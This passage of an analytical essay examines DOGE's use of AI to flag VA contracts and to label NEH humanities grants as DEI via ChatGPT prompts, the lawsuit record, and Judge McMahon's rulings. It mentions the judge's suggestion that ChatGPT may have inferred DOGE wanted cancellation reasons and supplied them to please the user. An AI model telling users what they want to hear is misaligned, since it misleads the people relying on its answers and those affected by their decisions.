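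Masnick, who uses AI every day, agrees that the technology can be useful, but he thinks expertise matters more. Looking back, he blames DOGE's failure on people who "don't understand how government works" and don't respect those who do, and on their conflicts of interest. Lack of expertise explains what happened with the internet contracts better than bad aims do, because even a ruthless cost-cutter doesn't want to take the VA offline.

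Lavingia's case also complicates Schneier and Sanders's argument. In an NPR interview carried in Michigan Public's *Former DOGE engineer says he was 'surprised'* (2025), he said he would have worked for any president to make it easier for veterans to collect benefits. He had expected to find easy savings and was surprised by how efficient the government was, though he still thought there was a lot of waste. He meant well but did not know how a hospital works. His good intentions also conflict with Masnick's harsher claim that DOGE was "a looting operation dressed up as reform", at least as a description of this tool.

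Schneier and Sanders are right that the VA case is weak evidence against AI in general, partly because many of the tool's faults were technical and avoidable. Even in 2025, OpenAI had models that accepted more than 50 times as much text as Lavingia's tool used. A current model can read a whole contract, look up its value in a public database and flag missing documents. It would probably also apply the exemption for audits and classify internet access as something the VA needs. Waldo Jaquith, who once oversaw IT contracting at the Treasury, told ProPublica that AI was "absolutely the wrong tool for this" and doubted that a language model could judge whether a price was reasonable without specialised training. That doubt is much less convincing now that a model can compare a price with thousands of similar contracts.

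Other objections would still apply. The tool flagged more than 500 contracts for work it classified as easy for VA staff to do, although the VA had a hiring freeze and planned to cut about 80,000 jobs. Lavingia conceded that outside firms might be better placed to do some of the work. Cary Coglianese, a law professor who studies government use of AI, said that bringing such work in-house could draw staff away from patients. The contract file doesn't show whether a hospital will have staff available next year, so officials would have to give the model their staffing plans. They would also have to decide which services are worth paying for and take responsibility for the decision.

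A stronger model might make human review harder. If a list is mostly right and comes with persuasive reasons, someone with a few hours to check hundreds of entries is likely to trust it and miss the bad ones. The VA would still need a way to find those mistakes afterwards, and it has struggled to do this with other AI tools. FedScoop reported that the VA's inspector general found the department had given clinical staff AI chat tools without proper oversight. The study, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, found risks to patient safety and a limited ability to monitor the tools' errors.

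## Who was responsible when ChatGPT judged humanities grants?

In the first three days of April 2025, DOGE cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the NEH. The NEH lawsuit left a much fuller record than exists for the VA, where it is still unclear how far officials relied on Lavingia's list. Two DOGE staff, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, ran the NEH review. Fox had been an associate at a private equity firm, and Cavanaugh had co-founded a start-up that managed intellectual property licences. Neither had worked in government, awarded grants or assessed scholarship.

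Masnick wrote about the case in Techdirt almost a year later. *DOGE Bro's Grant Review Process Was Literally Just Asking ChatGPT* (February 2026) drew on a proposed complaint from the Authors Guild, a writers' association suing over the cuts. *Turns Out The DOGE Bros Who Killed Humanities Grants Are Kinda Sensitive* followed in mid-March and covered the depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses under oath before trial. The next week he covered a ruling on the videos of those depositions.

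The evidence had taken months to come out. The government at first gave the court 27 documents as its complete record of the decision, and none of them mentioned AI. In December 2025, Judge Colleen McMahon ordered it to hand over the rest, and about 3,700 more documents followed, as McMahon (2026) recounts in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*. Cavanaugh and Fox testified in late January 2026, according to the transcripts listed by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), which was also suing.

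### How DOGE chose the grants

The review began inside the NEH before DOGE arrived. Trump had ordered agencies to end grants connected with DEI, environmental justice or "gender ideology", so NEH staff rated every grant awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable. Michael McDonald, the acting chairman, testified that the purpose was to identify grants for possible termination, but the staff review did not itself end any.

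Fox and Cavanaugh first met the agency's leaders on March 12, 2025. By then Fox had searched the grant descriptions for a list of "Detection Codes", which included "tribal", "immigrants", "gay", "equality" and "melting pot". He had also sorted grants under headings such as "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". On the day of the meeting, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a spreadsheet titled "Biden Grants", listing 1,295 awards with about $322 million unspent, and suggested that DOGE could take the money back.

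Fox then used ChatGPT on grants that NEH staff had rated not applicable, to find more that he could put "on the road to termination". He pasted in each grant's short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He requested a factual answer in under 120 characters, beginning with yes or no and followed by a brief explanation. Fox copied the answers into a column headed "DEI Rationale" and combined them with the staff's ratings. He and Cavanaugh did not read the applications or the experts' reviews.

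They ended up with about 1,477 grants to cancel and about 40 to keep. Most of those kept were archival projects, such as the papers of George Washington and Albert Einstein. Fox sent the termination letters from an address outside the NEH's email system. One version said that the recipients' grants no longer served the agency's priorities and broke the terms of their agreements, although DOGE had not checked for violations. This version did not mention DEI or ChatGPT, so recipients had no chance to dispute the model's answer about their work.

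The cuts came to more than $100 million, about half the NEH's yearly budget, according to Fortune (2026). DOGE claimed on X that it had saved $163 million.

### The Colfax film

One grant was for a documentary about the Colfax massacre of 1873, in which former Confederates and Klan members in Louisiana murdered dozens of Black men. The description called the massacre the worst anti-Black violence of Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War. ChatGPT answered yes, because the film "explores a historical event that significantly impacted Black civil rights".

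404 Media's *I Watched 6 Hours of DOGE Bro Testimony* reports that when a lawyer asked Fox under oath whether he agreed, he said he did because the film was "focused on a singular race" and was "not for the benefit of humankind", though he then walked back the second remark. McDonald, who has a doctorate in literature, testified that he did not think the grant was DEI, but DOGE still cancelled it.

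Fox had asked ChatGPT about any connection with diversity, and a film about racial violence does have one. Other yes answers were wrong even by that loose standard. ChatGPT answered yes for restoring the oldest building in Albany, a Dutch colonial house, on the grounds that the work celebrated Dutch colonial culture, and for an edition of ancient Roman laws because the project "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". A current model would probably get the house and the Roman laws right, but it might well still answer yes for the Colfax film, because the question was too broad.

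McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that DOGE wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please the user. Chatbots do tend to agree with people, but the words "at all" in the prompt are a simpler explanation. ChatGPT also sometimes answered no, as it did for a programme in which veterans and other West Texans would discuss war literature, because it "focuses on veterans". It answered yes for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans because the series recognised their contributions. The obvious difference between the two projects was that the second named an ethnic group.

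### How Masnick's account compares with the record

Masnick's first complaint is that nobody told ChatGPT what DEI meant. The government has admitted this, and also that Fox was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. Fox could barely explain it himself. He kept referring the lawyer to Trump's executive order, which he could not remember, and eventually offered "gender fluidity" as one part of it. Masnick says Cavanaugh couldn't define DEI either, which is unfair, since Cavanaugh did give a definition, though a hostile one, when he called it making decisions on "something other than merit".

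Masnick also argues that neither man knew enough to judge the grants. GO Magazine's *Lawsuit Reveals DOGE Bros Used ChatGPT To Cancel LGBTQ Grants* quotes Cavanaugh's answer that a well-informed person doesn't need "a scholarly peer-reviewed background" to recognise a grant that lists DEI in its description. When asked which books had informed him, he said there were none. He has a point about grants that openly advertise DEI, but Fox used ChatGPT on grants where the NEH's own staff had found no connection with DEI, and expertise mattered most for those.

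Masnick's claim that DOGE "locked out" the experts is too strong. DOGE's list started from the staff's ratings, so the NEH's experts took part in the early sorting, but they could not save a grant. On April 1 McDonald asked Fox to spare projects whose stated rationale showed no DEI component, and Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox "both rejected" the recommendation. This falls short of the human review that the VA claimed for its contracts, because the person with the knowledge could not reject the result.

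The record also supports Masnick's view that McDonald had not chosen the grants. In the same email, McDonald told Fox that "it's your decision". But Masnick wrote in February that DOGE had forged McDonald's signature, and in March that it had "effectively forged" it. Forgery usually means signing for someone without permission, and McDonald had allowed DOGE staff to type his name on the letters. Masnick also wrote in the March post that McDonald "went along" with the cuts and "signed off" on them, which doesn't fit the accusation. McMahon's phrase for the signature, "a fig leaf", is more accurate, and arguably more damning for McDonald.

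Masnick also gets some smaller details wrong. In the February post, he writes that Fox fed grant titles to ChatGPT, but the complaint he quotes just below refers to short descriptions. He corrected this in March. He also calls the NEH a century-old institution, but Congress created it in 1965.

His figure of "hundreds of millions" of dollars is harder to judge. The court puts the loss at more than $100 million, and elsewhere in the March post Masnick writes "a hundred million dollars". The full value of the grants may well have been higher, because many recipients had already received part of their money, but if Masnick meant the full value, he should have said so. William Goldstein, for example, who was writing a biography of the playwright Larry Kramer, had received $50,000 of his $60,000 when DOGE ended his grant.

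A larger weakness of the February post is that Masnick treats one side's complaint as proof. He wrote, "Now we have the receipts," but he mostly had allegations. Sworn testimony and emails later confirmed most of them.

### Did ChatGPT decide anything?

Masnick's headline suggests that asking ChatGPT was the entire review, which would mean a chatbot selected the grants. In the March post, he instead says Fox had asked it "to justify what he'd already decided to do". By that account, people had already selected the grants and ChatGPT wrote excuses for their choices.

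There is good evidence that ChatGPT affected the selection. Fox used it to find grants that the staff had not flagged, and Cavanaugh agreed that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep. McMahon found no case in which Fox disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale and spared the grant. She counts 1,057 grants that DOGE cancelled as DEI, though that figure doesn't separate ChatGPT's labels from those of NEH staff.

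The evidence that DOGE had largely made up its mind beforehand is stronger. Cavanaugh was writing about clawing back the money on the day he first met the NEH's leaders. McDonald said the aim was "a clean slate", and Adam Wolfson, another senior NEH official, testified that DOGE's targets grew from DEI to anything that did not fit the new administration's priorities. The strongest evidence is that about 400 of the cancelled grants had no DEI label. DOGE kept only about 40 grants, so a "no" from ChatGPT gave a grant very little protection.

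So ChatGPT probably made little difference to which grants survived, with a few possible exceptions. Masnick noticed that DOGE kept funding work on George Washington's papers, while ChatGPT flagged a project to catalogue those of Thomas Gage, a British general in the American Revolution, for promoting "inclusivity and diversity in historical research". If ChatGPT hadn't flagged the Gage project, DOGE might have kept it along with the other projects on the Revolution.

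McMahon gives both explanations without choosing between them. She writes that DOGE ended the 1,057 grants because of DEI "and that basis alone", but a few pages later she writes that DOGE had "uniformly flagged" the grants because they dated from Biden's presidency. These statements conflict, but her legal conclusion doesn't depend on which is right, because she held that either reason was unconstitutional.

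The difference matters more for preventing a repeat. If ChatGPT selected the grants, Fox is responsible for choosing the tool, writing a bad prompt and failing to check the answers. A definition of DEI, a test on a sample of grants and a reviewer with the power to say no would have helped.

If ChatGPT only supplied reasons, those safeguards would have saved few grants. DOGE would have had fewer grants to label as DEI, but it could have cancelled the rest anyway, as it did with the other 400. In that case, whoever decided to clear out the Biden-era grants is responsible, and the danger of the tool is that it produces reasons with very little effort. Fox could fill a spreadsheet with hundreds of individual explanations without anyone considering any of the applications. McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written the explanations. When he asked Fox to spare the grants with weak rationales,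 he was treating a chatbot's text as though it explained DOGE's decisions.

In that case, an agency that uses AI to justify a decision should keep the prompt and the answers, and tell the people affected. The NEH's grant holders learned about the prompt only because they sued.

### The ruling on the videos

The scholarly associations that were suing put the deposition videos on YouTube, and the government asked McMahon to have them removed "from the internet". It cited harassment of the witnesses and later reported death threats against Fox. McMahon ordered the associations to take the videos down while she considered the request, but by then other people had copied them widely.

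After a hearing on March 17, 2026, she refused to restrict the videos. In the passages Masnick quoted on Techdirt, she gave three reasons: the testimony concerned officials' public work, the government had not shown a specific and serious injury, and an order against the plaintiffs would do little about copies already online. She called the threats "deeply troubling" but said criminal law was the way to deal with them.

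She also rebuked the plaintiffs for sending the full videos to her chambers without permission and refused to award them legal fees. Masnick reported this too and thought her criticism was fair. Although he mocked the two men at length, he wrote that nobody should send death threats.

### The ruling on the grants

On May 7, 2026, McMahon ruled against the government without a trial, because she found no genuine dispute about the important facts. She held that the terminations were unlawful for three reasons:

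- **DOGE had no authority.** Congress gave the NEH's chairperson the power over its grants, and Trump's orders only allowed DOGE to advise.
- **They violated the First Amendment.** The government had punished private scholars for views it associated with DEI or with the previous administration.
- **They violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection.** DOGE had used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose what to cancel.

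The government tried to blame ChatGPT for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon compared this to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, she wrote, so the classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". She added that lawyers who file briefs with citations invented by AI could make the same excuse. Her ruling is the clearest answer so far on who was responsible, and it applies whether ChatGPT chose the grants or only explained the choice. A more accurate model would not have made the cuts lawful either. McMahon held that it "did not matter" whether a DEI label was correct, because DOGE had treated the label as grounds for termination.

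The government's other arguments were more serious. It said that the case was a contract dispute that belonged in a different court, that McDonald had made the final decision, and that the government does not have to pay for every kind of speech. It also argued that an elected administration may change its priorities and cut waste. In a statement to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the administration claimed "a clear mandate to eliminate waste, fraud and abuse".

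McMahon accepted that a new administration can set different priorities for future grants. But these grants had already been awarded, and the law that created the NEH directs it to support work on the culture of "a minority, inner city, rural, or tribal community". DOGE had used "tribal" as a search term for grants to cancel. McMahon also found no evidence that anyone had compared the merit of the projects. On savings, Cavanaugh acknowledged in his deposition that the deficit had not gone down.

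McMahon's finding about who decided to end the grants may be the most open to challenge. McDonald had testified that he "was the final decider", and judges are normally reluctant to reject sworn testimony without a trial. McMahon rejected it because McDonald's own emails contradicted it. Even if a higher court disagreed with her, her findings of two constitutional violations could stand, since they depend on why the government ended the grants, not on who ended them.

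Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had used the messaging app Signal, which automatically deleted some of their messages. McMahon criticised the government for failing to preserve records but refused to impose penalties, because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not shown that anyone deleted them to obstruct the case.

The judgment permanently bars the government from enforcing the terminations. The government must withdraw the termination letters but does not have to pay the money immediately, according to Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*. The NEH has begun restoring the grants, according to the Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. It is unclear whether the government has appealed. The NEH could be restoring the grants either way, because an agency normally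 has to obey an injunction during an appeal unless a court suspends it.
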